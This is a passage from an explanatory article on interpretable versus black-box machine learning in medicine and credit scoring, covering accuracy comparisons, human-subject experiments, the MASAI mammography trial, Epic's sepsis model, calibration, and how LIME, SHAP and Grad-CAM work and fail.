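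Concept-based networks explain a diagnosis with named findings instead of examples. The network first estimates findings that people have labelled, such as "fluid around the lung, 0.8", and then computes the diagnosis from those estimates, often with a simple weighted sum. This last step is as readable as a point score, and a radiologist who sees no fluid can set that value to zero and get a new answer. However, the number may carry information besides the finding it was trained to predict. If fluid is more common in images from one hospital, the network can raise its "fluid" estimate when it detects that hospital's scanner. A radiologist who corrects the estimate would then be changing information about both the fluid and the scanner.

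In their 2021 survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can follow, from partially interpretable ones. They often prefer the fully interpretable kind. Prototype networks are only partially interpretable, because a person can't read most of what they compute. This matters for the dispute over accuracy because Rudin's claims about images concern these networks.

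### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, and wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. In 2018, for example, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black-box model and explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues later compared seven methods on the same credit data in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024). An eight-layer neural network had an AUC of 0.792, boosted trees (a black-box method that adds up many small decision trees) had 0.789, and a readable additive model had 0.806. The results varied by about 0.025 between test sets, so these three were practically tied. A decision tree with seven end points was about 72 percent accurate, the same as the neural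 network.

Such ties occur because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of one murder. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) develops a theory of when some of those models will be simple. Suppose every complex model has a simple model within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models differ. Then every ball of radius δ around a good complex model contains a simple model. If 20 of these balls fit without overlapping, and they contain only good models, there are at least 20 simple, good models.

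The conclusion depends on there being many good models and on each complex model having a simple model close to it. Rudin and Zhong's team trace the abundance of good models partly to noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs don't determine. The theory gives less support to the claim about images, because a photograph usually determines whether it shows a sparrow, while a borrower's data don't determine whether the borrower will default.

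The Rashomon effect also creates a problem for anyone who wants reasons, because readable models that are about equally accurate can rely on different inputs. On the FICO data, scrambling one input, a measure of how much of their available credit people were using, raised the loss of logistic regression by 23 percent but made no difference to the additive model. Two banks could therefore give the same applicant different reasons, each completely faithful to the bank's own model. The 2024 paper treats this variety as an opportunity, because experts can search the good models for one that is fairer or agrees better with what they know.

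More recent comparisons on tabular data find a small loss in performance from using interpretable models in some cases and none in others. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black-box model had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model had 0.900, a loss the paper calls real. The black box would correctly order about 17 more of every 1,000 random pairs of a positive and a negative case. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, on two datasets and fell slightly short on three. It also beat the older interpretable models on nearly every dataset, so those models had missed some of the useful information in the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets,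 but adds that boosted trees generally beat deep networks on such data.

Making a readable model short enough to use by hand can also make it perform slightly worse. When Struck and Ustun's team dropped the limits on 2HELPS2B, the AUC rose from 0.819 to 0.837, but the model used 21 variables and fractional weights.

Rudin objects to comparing readable and black-box models on fixed datasets. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. Reading the models exposed false assumptions and errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. This is a good reason to use readable models during development, but a team could still train a black-box model on the corrected data afterwards, and Rudin doesn't report how much that would have helped.

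The 2021 survey claims that interpretable image networks keep their accuracy even on the hardest benchmarks, but it cites work from 2018 to 2020 on partially interpretable networks. *Enhancing AI Interpretability* still describes deep networks as generally the best performers where data are plentiful. Requiring full readability reduces performance much more for text. No model that a person can read from start to finish writes or answers questions nearly as well as a current language model, so a rule that allowed only fully readable models would exclude language models from high-stakes uses.

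Rudin's policy proposals partly address this. One would forbid a black-box model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. With AUCs of 0.917 and 0.900, the ban might not apply, but the hospital or bank would know how much accuracy it gained by using a model it couldn't read. The survey also exempts decisions that people can easily verify or change afterwards, such as an outline of the heart's chambers on a scan.

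*Evaluating Explanation Methods* draws the opposite conclusion from its own small gap, finding that an accurate black-box model with post hoc explanations shows most of what the additive model would have shown, as long as the features aren't strongly correlated. But during development, a programming error reversed the sign of every explanation from LIME, the method used in the husky experiment. The team caught the error, but it supports Rudin's warning that an explained black box leaves two models to debug.

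### Whether people notice the mistakes they can see

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) judges interpretable models the most promising answer to opacity in medicine, ahead of both post hoc explanation and reliance on a proven track record. But Grote criticizes the idea that opacity is bad in itself, arguing that it is a problem only insofar as it may keep a model from working on new patients or keep doctors from making good decisions with it. If so, a readable model has no advantage over a black box unless it helps with at least one of these problems, which has to be tested by experiment.

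In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested how being able to read a model affects people's decisions, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that added up weighted features. Some could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features for some people and eight for others, but everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions.

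People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, and on average everyone would have done better by accepting the model's price.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same happened in a second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels, and in the fourth.

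In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, it essentially disappeared for people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the visible weights probably overloaded people with information, so that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

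Rudin and Chen's team offer a partial reply in their 2021 survey. They argue that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", so there is no reason to expect people to follow a clear model more closely. That explains the results for the ordinary apartments but not for the one with three bathrooms, where the participants had the information they needed to distrust the model and still did worse than people without it.

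Rudin's side can also point out that the participants were members of the public with no expertise in property, paid between $1 and $2.50 for a short online task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that experts might behave differently. The disadvantage also depended on how the task was presented, so a hospital might reduce it by asking doctors for their own estimate first or by flagging unusual patients.

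A better reply is that the researchers read the model's weights, saw that it would overvalue bathrooms, and designed the apartment to exploit this, which they say would have been harder with a black-box model. A developer could have found the same flaw and added a pairwise term for bedrooms and bathrooms before anyone used the model. Specialists who had time to read the whole model found the asthma pattern in the same way. These examples are a strong case for giving developers models they can read. But Rudin also expects a judge to notice, during a hearing, that a rule list leaves out the current charge, and that judge is in much the same position as the people who missed the bathrooms.

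## The argument for trusting tested performance instead

If people can overlook a mistake in a model they can read, a hospital may learn more from testing how often the model is wrong than from asking doctors to inspect it for mistakes. On this third view, doctors are justified in relying on a model because tests have shown it to be reliable, whether or not anyone knows how it works. Many who hold this view write about medicine, which they say has always worked this way.

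### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The argument is that where people know little about causes, a measured result deserves more confidence than the theory that explains it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before researchers understood its mechanism. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for more than half a century, and how it does so is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it, but stopped early because more of them were getting the disease and dying than in the comparison group.

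Doctors' judgement can be just as opaque as a model's. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses often can't say exactly what led to the decision. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, argues that if medicine accepts incomplete explanations from doctors, it can accept them from a model too, provided the model has passed its tests.

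*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) adds that many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. They trust a drug because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and other experts keep scrutinising it. But the comparison with drugs supports trusting AI only if the AI has been through similar trials. Babic and colleagues noted that the FDA had cleared most AI-based devices because they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Unlike the contents of a tablet, a model's inputs also change with the scanner, the record system and the habits of the staff.

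Defenders of testing read the asthma case differently too. The pneumonia networks predicted who would die under the usual care, and they were probably right about asthmatic patients. The mistake would have been to use them to decide whom to send home, a task nobody had tested them on. Their remedy is to restrict each model to the tasks it has been tested on and passed, much as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions. This is sound advice, but the researchers noticed the mismatch because they had read the rule. A trial of the model as an admission tool could also have exposed it, but by sending asthmatic patients home.

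### Reliability as a reason for belief

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this view a philosophical basis called computational reliabilism. They hold that doctors are justified in believing a model's output if the model gives trustworthy outputs most of the time. Lucky guesses can also be right, but a series of them is no reason to expect the next guess to be right. In their example, a black-box model calculates chemotherapy doses, and doctors may believe that a dose is correct because the model is reliable, even though they cannot follow the calculation.

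Reliability itself needs evidence, and Durán and Jongsma list four kinds. Developers can compare outputs with known solutions and real data, check whether a result depends on some artificial feature of the model, point to the successes and failures of earlier systems, and ask experts to judge the results. Developers of self-driving vehicles combine evidence in a similar way when they seek approval with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

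Durán and Jongsma doubt that a post hoc explanation can replace this evidence. The explanation comes from a second algorithm, and a doctor has no better reason to believe its heat map than to believe the original diagnosis. A third algorithm that explained the second would need justifying too. This reasoning doesn't apply to a point score such as 2HELPS2B, which needs no second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma's main argument against interpretable models is a suggestion that restricting medicine to them might defeat the purpose of using AI, but that depends on how much accuracy is lost. They are also inconsistent about transparency. They write that reliabilism does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black-box model is reliable.

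They do not think a reliable output settles what to do. Suppose a model correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both groups could say they were putting safety first.

Gerdes gives a harder example, in which a well-tested model recommends that a patient with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Gerdes argues that without some explanation of why, the doctor can't discuss the choice properly and the patient can't give informed consent. Durán and Jongsma would reply that the doctor has to explain the treatments and their consequences, not the algorithm. That may be enough if the doctor can find a medical reason in the patient's records. If not, the patient has to decide about major surgery based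 on the model's track record.

### Why explanations might make things worse

Babic and colleagues think that asking for an explanation, even as an extra safeguard, could do harm. They call the false impression of understanding that people get from a post hoc explanation "ersatz understanding." Readers may fit the explanation into a story they already believe and become too confident. After an accident, an investigator may have to sort through several partial explanations as well as find the fault. If regulators approved only models that are easy to explain, developers might have to give up accuracy on images and genetic data, where complex models do best.

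Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also doubt that current explanation methods can support decisions about single patients. Doctors tend to assume that the model responded to whatever they would have looked for in the highlighted area of a heat map. According to Gerdes, people on this side of the debate do find explanations useful for auditing a model. DeGrave's team used saliency maps this way to look for shortcuts across many COVID-19 images. The two sides therefore disagree more about what a doctor should see next to one patient's scan than about what developers should do.

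*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), replies that even an approximate explanation can give doctors a working understanding of a model, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. Experiments can test whether explanations improve accuracy.

Babic and colleagues would prefer to let users change a patient's data and see how the output changes. This resembles a post hoc explanation, but every answer comes from the model itself. They also make an exception for decisions about fairness. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and a model decides who gets one, they want an interpretable model, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because patients are owed a procedure with known rules. Measuring a model's accuracy cannot show that it shares out the machines fairly.

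### A trial with 105,934 women

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) provides unusually good evidence of tested performance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it.

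The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of interval cancers, and Gommers and colleagues give the rates.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
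|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard screening, which meant ruling out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent higher. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the trial met that standard. But the interval includes no difference, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial, but the difference could be due to chance.

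Based on the sensitivity figures, screening found about 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. Screening therefore found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Since the groups were formed at random, most of the extra cancers would probably not have been discovered within two years otherwise. Some may have become dangerous later and others may never have, so it will take longer follow-up to find out how much the women gained from the extra diagnoses.

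Radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do, and the comparison is valid whether or not anyone can explain the risk scores. But the radiologists saw the software's marks on the images, and no group received the scores without the marks, so the trial doesn't show whether radiologists needed that help to understand the software.

### The sepsis model that hospitals tested late

A trial shows that a system is reliable for the patients, equipment and staff involved. The main objection to relying on such tests is that the cases a model is later used on may differ from those it was trained or tested on, a problem called distribution shift. The model may also fail in groups too small to affect the overall result.

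Both problems appear in a sepsis prediction model that Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers tested the model and found it substantially less accurate than Epic had claimed, MedCity News (2021) reported. It raised alerts on nearly a fifth of hospitalised patients but rarely caught a case that a clinician had missed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests, so at worst the model did no better than guessing.

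Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor also contributed. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an alert could result from their own suspicion.

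Further testing exposed this failure without any help from explanations, which supports the case for testing. But the model was a logistic regression, a type that people can often read, and Epic kept it proprietary. An outside expert with a list of its weights might have questioned the use of antibiotics as an input in 2018, before hundreds of hospitals had installed it. Testing also protects patients only if someone acts on the result. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

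Epic released a second version in 2022, based on boosted trees, which are much harder to interpret. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, after each system had adjusted the model to its own past patients. The new version beat the old one at every site. Not all of the improvement can be attributed to the change of model type, because Epic had also corrected earlier faults in the method.

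| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If all four sites had aimed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, a score of 20 would have flagged a patient at Michigan but not at the other three. The model also gives no reliable prediction in the first hour if a blood count is missing. At Michigan, this excluded 30 percent of the sepsis cases from the test. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. Their study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts save lives.

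Tested performance is harder to establish for small groups of patients. Wong and colleagues found no sign that the model worked disproportionately badly for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity. But MetroHealth's 103,818 encounters included only 30 sepsis cases among Asian patients, and 7 among patients whose race was recorded as "other". If a model caught 4 of 7 cases, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 18 to 90 percent. Even a perfect record proves little in a small sample. After n cases without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases without a failure in each group. Someone who reads a model's rules can notice a bad one even if it affects very few patients.

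### Right on average and right every time

A model with a good average can also be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related questions. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and related questions, their average fell to 85.8 percent.

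Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with random errors, will be right four times in a row only 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). Kelly and colleagues also chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so their results don't show how often models fail in ordinary work. But their method would suit a hospital, which could run the same scan through the model several times, or crop it slightly differently, and count how often the diagnosis changes. This needs no new patients and would reveal some faults that a single score doesn't show.

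### Leaving uncertain cases to people

A model with some errors may still be safe to use if its outputs show which cases are doubtful. This requires calibration, meaning that outputs match observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives 0.87 to 1,000 X-rays, about 870 of those patients have pneumonia. To measure calibration, developers sort the outputs into bands and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average output in band b − share of positive cases in band b|

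where n_b is the number of cases in a band and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero.

A hospital can then let the model decide the clear cases and refer the rest to a person. Suppose a radiologist's reading counts as a loss of 1 unit, a wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 50, and the radiologist is wrong in 3 percent of these cases. If q is the probability that the model is right, leaving the case to the model has an expected loss of 50 × (1 − q). Referring it has an expected loss of 1 + 50 × 0.03 = 2.5. Referral has the lower expected loss whenever q is below 0.95, so the X-ray with an output of 0.87 should go to the radiologist. MASAI used risk scores more cautiously, since a radiologist still read every mammogram.

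The calculation fails if q is wrong, and a model can be calibrated overall without being calibrated for every group of patients. Suppose 90 percent of the patients with an output of 0.87 come from a large hospital, where 90 percent of them have pneumonia, and the rest come from a small clinic, where 60 percent do. Across both sites, 87 percent have pneumonia, so the output looks correct, but it is far too high for the clinic's patients. Distribution shift can also make outputs too high, and the model would then keep cases that it should have referred.

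The simplest way for a language model to refer a question to a person is to decline to answer it. Testers can measure how well a model does this by taking the questions it didn't answer correctly and calculating the share on which it guessed instead of declining. This rate doesn't show how often the model is wrong overall. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 6 of the other 10 has a rate of 60 percent, while one that answers 40 correctly and guesses on 6 of the other 60 has a rate of 10 percent. A hospital would get six wrong answers from either model, but choosing the one with the lower rate would leave its staff 54 questions to answer instead of 4.

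### Answers that people can check directly

Sometimes nobody needs the model's reasons or its track record, because the output itself can be checked. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Kelly and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in which AI helped make progress that a computer has formally verified. One tool for such checks is Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Its kernel, a small core program, verifies that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so it rejects a step that depends on a sign error, which a human reader may miss. If the proof passes, the theorem is proved, however the model found the proof. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof.

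Few medical outputs are easy to check, apart from marked spots on a scan. On the day of a decision, nobody can check a patient's predicted risk of death. US law makes a related distinction by regulating some medical software more lightly if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations. Checking also has to take less time than doing the work again. If a radiologist must read the whole scan to confirm that the software missed nothing, the software has saved no time.

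### Where the three views disagree on the facts

Nobody in this dispute objects to testing, and most accept that explanations can help specialists to audit a model. The disagreement over what else to require depends largely on five questions of fact:

1. Do explanations show what the model used? If post hoc explanations are often unfaithful, requiring them protects nobody, and the choice is between readable models and tests alone. The same applies to the reasons that language models write.
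2. Do people catch more errors when they see accurate reasons? In the apartment experiments, people who could see a model's weights sometimes caught fewer. If doctors do no better, readable models are useful mainly to developers and auditors.
3. How much accuracy would a readable model lose on the task in question? The loss is often small for tables of patient or credit data and very large for text, so a single answer for all of AI is unlikely.
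4. Can tests find a fault before it harms people? That depends on how many cases each group provides, how quickly conditions change, and whether hospitals repeat the tests on their own patients.
5. Can someone check the output itself in the time available? If so, a model with unknown reasons and a modest track record may still be safe to use.

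## Do explanation methods show what the model used?

Whether a post hoc explanation is faithful depends on what the method computes. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, can score any model's inputs by changing them and recording the output. A third, Grad-CAM, draws heat maps from the inner layers of an image network.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

LIME, the method from the husky experiment, imitates a black-box model near a single case. To explain an output of 0.87 for a chest X-ray, it runs the model on many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and looks for the weighted sum g that minimises

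Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the model's output for an altered copy z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which patches are still visible. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, so the sum must fit most closely near the original. The software assigns weights to at most K patches, which keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 in an image example.

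The user must choose K and σ, and both affect the result. A large σ makes the explanation describe the model's behaviour over a wide range of altered copies of the image, while a small σ leaves few copies with enough weight to matter. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is highly non-linear even near the original. But the software can measure how badly the sum fits the copies and report this with the explanation.

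### SHAP: dividing the output among the features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's output among its features, and called the result SHAP. Imagine that the features join the model one at a time. A feature's score is the average change in output when it joins, over every possible order:

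φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S of F that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known.

With two features the calculation is short. Suppose a pneumonia model has these outputs:

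| | No fever | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal oxygen** | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **Low oxygen** | 0.30 | 0.87 |

A patient has both fever and low oxygen, and each finding is treated as normal until it is added. Adding fever first raises the output from 0.10 to 0.20, a change of 0.10. Adding it second raises the output from 0.30 to 0.87, a change of 0.57. Its Shapley value is the average of the two changes, 0.335. Low oxygen raises the output by 0.20 if added first and by 0.67 if added second, so its Shapley value is 0.435. The baseline and the two Shapley values add up to the output: 0.10 + 0.335 + 0.435 = 0.87.

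The scores leave out the interaction. Fever alone adds 0.10 and low oxygen alone adds 0.20, and the remaining 0.47 appears only when the patient has both. The formula gives half of that to each feature. A second model in which fever always adds 0.335 and low oxygen always adds 0.435 would give this patient the same output and the same scores. But if the fever goes away, the first model's output falls to 0.30 and the second's only to 0.535. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first model now gives "no pneumonia" and the second still gives "pneumonia", and a doctor could not have predicted this from the scores.

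Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have three properties together. The scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But the scores depend on how the software fills in absent features. It usually draws their values from other patients as if the features were independent, which can create impossible patients, such as an eight-year-old who has smoked for thirty years. The model's outputs for these patients then affect the scores for real ones.

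An exact calculation also needs the output for every combination of features. The 46 features in the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion combinations, so the software usually has to approximate. One approximation, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum as LIME does but replaces LIME's weights with ones that lead to Shapley values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME on synthetic data.

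### Grad-CAM: a heat map from the last layers

The later layers of an image network contain feature maps, which are small grids of numbers that show where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of the last such layer into one heat map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first calculate a weight for each feature map Aᵏ:

αₖ = average over all grid cells of ∂y/∂Aᵏ

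The derivative measures how much the score y for a diagnosis would change if the value in one cell changed slightly. The heat map is then

L = max(0, Σ αₖ Aᵏ)

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 2 and 1 gets 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 and is highlighted. A cell where they are 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which the formula changes to 0, so Grad-CAM leaves out evidence against the diagnosis. Two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used had a grid of 14 by 14 cells. On a 224-by-224-pixel X-ray, each cell would cover 16 by 16 pixels, so the map can show roughly where something mattered but not its exact outline. The map also doesn't show what the network detected there.

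### Heat maps from networks with random weights

A saliency map can't show what a network has learned if the map looks the same after that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this as a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a network trained to recognise everyday objects and replaced its weights with random numbers, one block at a time from the output backwards, until all the weights were random. They redrew the maps at each stage.

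Maps from Grad-CAM changed, and so did plain gradient maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, did not change at all. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, and its maps did not change either. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The signs of its scores were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after many blocks had lost their weights, so a person looking at the map could have missed the change.

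In a second test, the team shuffled the labels of handwritten digits and trained networks to memorise them. The networks gave the assigned label for over 95 percent of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model.

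These results are direct evidence that the methods that failed are unfaithful, because the tests don't rely on human opinion about which area is right. They aren't evidence against the methods that passed, but passing shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, not that it highlights the right things. Adebayo and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement.

Later researchers disputed how much the failures show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When it used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from its maps for a random one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that don't modify the gradients,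 including a version of SHAP, responded when the weights were randomised. The original failures are therefore a reason to avoid certain methods, or to test them on the task at hand, but not to reject all heat maps.

The resemblance to edge detectors has been harder to dismiss. *Feature salience* (2026) trained networks on images with no watermarks, watermarks that gave away the answer, or watermarks unrelated to it. The watermarks' scores depended mostly on how conspicuous they were, and much less on whether the network had learned to associate them with the answer. A high score for an unrelated watermark could still be faithful, since a conspicuous mark may change the output of a network that never learned to use it. But storing bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones also made watermarks score much lower. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, so a pixel stored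 as 0 scores 0 however much the network depends on it. A radiologist who saw an unmarked area on such a map could not conclude that the network had ignored it.

### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how well heat maps locate disease. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of test X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again as a human benchmark. The team tested seven saliency methods on networks trained to recognise the findings. They calculated overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, and hit rate, how often the hottest point of the map fell inside the radiologists' outline.

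Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average overlap was still about a quarter worse than the human benchmark. According to the 2022 version of the study, its hit rate was 29 percent worse. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76 percent lower. Grad-CAM generally did worst on small, scattered or irregularly shaped findings, as one would expect from a coarse grid. It did better than the human benchmark on two findings, including consolidation (air spaces of the lung filling with fluid or other material), where its overlap was 56 percent higher.

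Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presents Saporta and colleagues' study as a warning about heat maps, but the study measures the maps' agreement with radiologists, not their faithfulness to the network. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the network had an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point fell on the device only 36 percent of the time. Perhaps the network recognised a pacemaker from a short piece of wire, in which case a faithful map would overlap very little with an outline of the whole device. Or it may have used a shortcut, or the map may have been wrong. Saporta and colleagues say they can't tell whether the network or the saliency method was responsible for the mismatch. The result still matters to a doctor who wants the map to locate a lesion, because it will often mark the wrong place.

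*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests the two questions separately. It compares heat maps with radiologists' markings and checks whether the maps overlap with a finding more than with randomly placed boxes. It then covers the image one patch at a time, which takes 256 runs of the model per X-ray. If a map is faithful, covering its hottest patches should affect the output most. Heat maps from ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three tests, while every medical vision-language model in the study failed at least one. These results are encouraging for networks like CheXNet, but they give a hospital no reason to trust heat maps from newer models that can also answer questions about a scan.

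### Different scores for the same prediction

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on one prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 who use such methods at work, and 21 had seen them give conflicting results. The team then compared six methods on four datasets. One of its measures is the overlap between two explanations' top features:

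feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both.

On a neural network trained with COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Among the 11 highest-scoring words in news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10 percent of the time. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a feature agreement of 0.95, but this is weak evidence that either is right because both fit a weighted sum to the same patches. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had almost no rank correlation (0.001).

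Explanation methods can give different scores without any of them being unfaithful. Suppose a model calculates risk as 3 × (days of fever) + 1 × (earlier hospital stays). A patient has had 2 days of fever, which is average, and 6 earlier stays, when the average is 1.

| Method | Fever | Earlier stays |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 |
| SHAP | 0 | 5 |

The gradient is how much the score changes with one more day or one more stay. Multiplying it by the patient's values gives the number of points each feature contributes to the total. For a weighted sum with independent features, SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the patient's value and the average, which shows why this patient's score differs from the average score. All three rows are correct, but they measure different things, and a doctor who is told only that they show "importance" won't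 know what each one measures.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces these conflicts to mathematical choices that users rarely see, such as how to define a feature's absence. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements, so better software will not remove the conflicts.

Users have no agreed way to choose between different methods' results. In Krishna and colleagues' online study, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do in 86 percent of their answers. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a company that has to explain a decision could exploit the differences between methods to give whatever explanation it likes.

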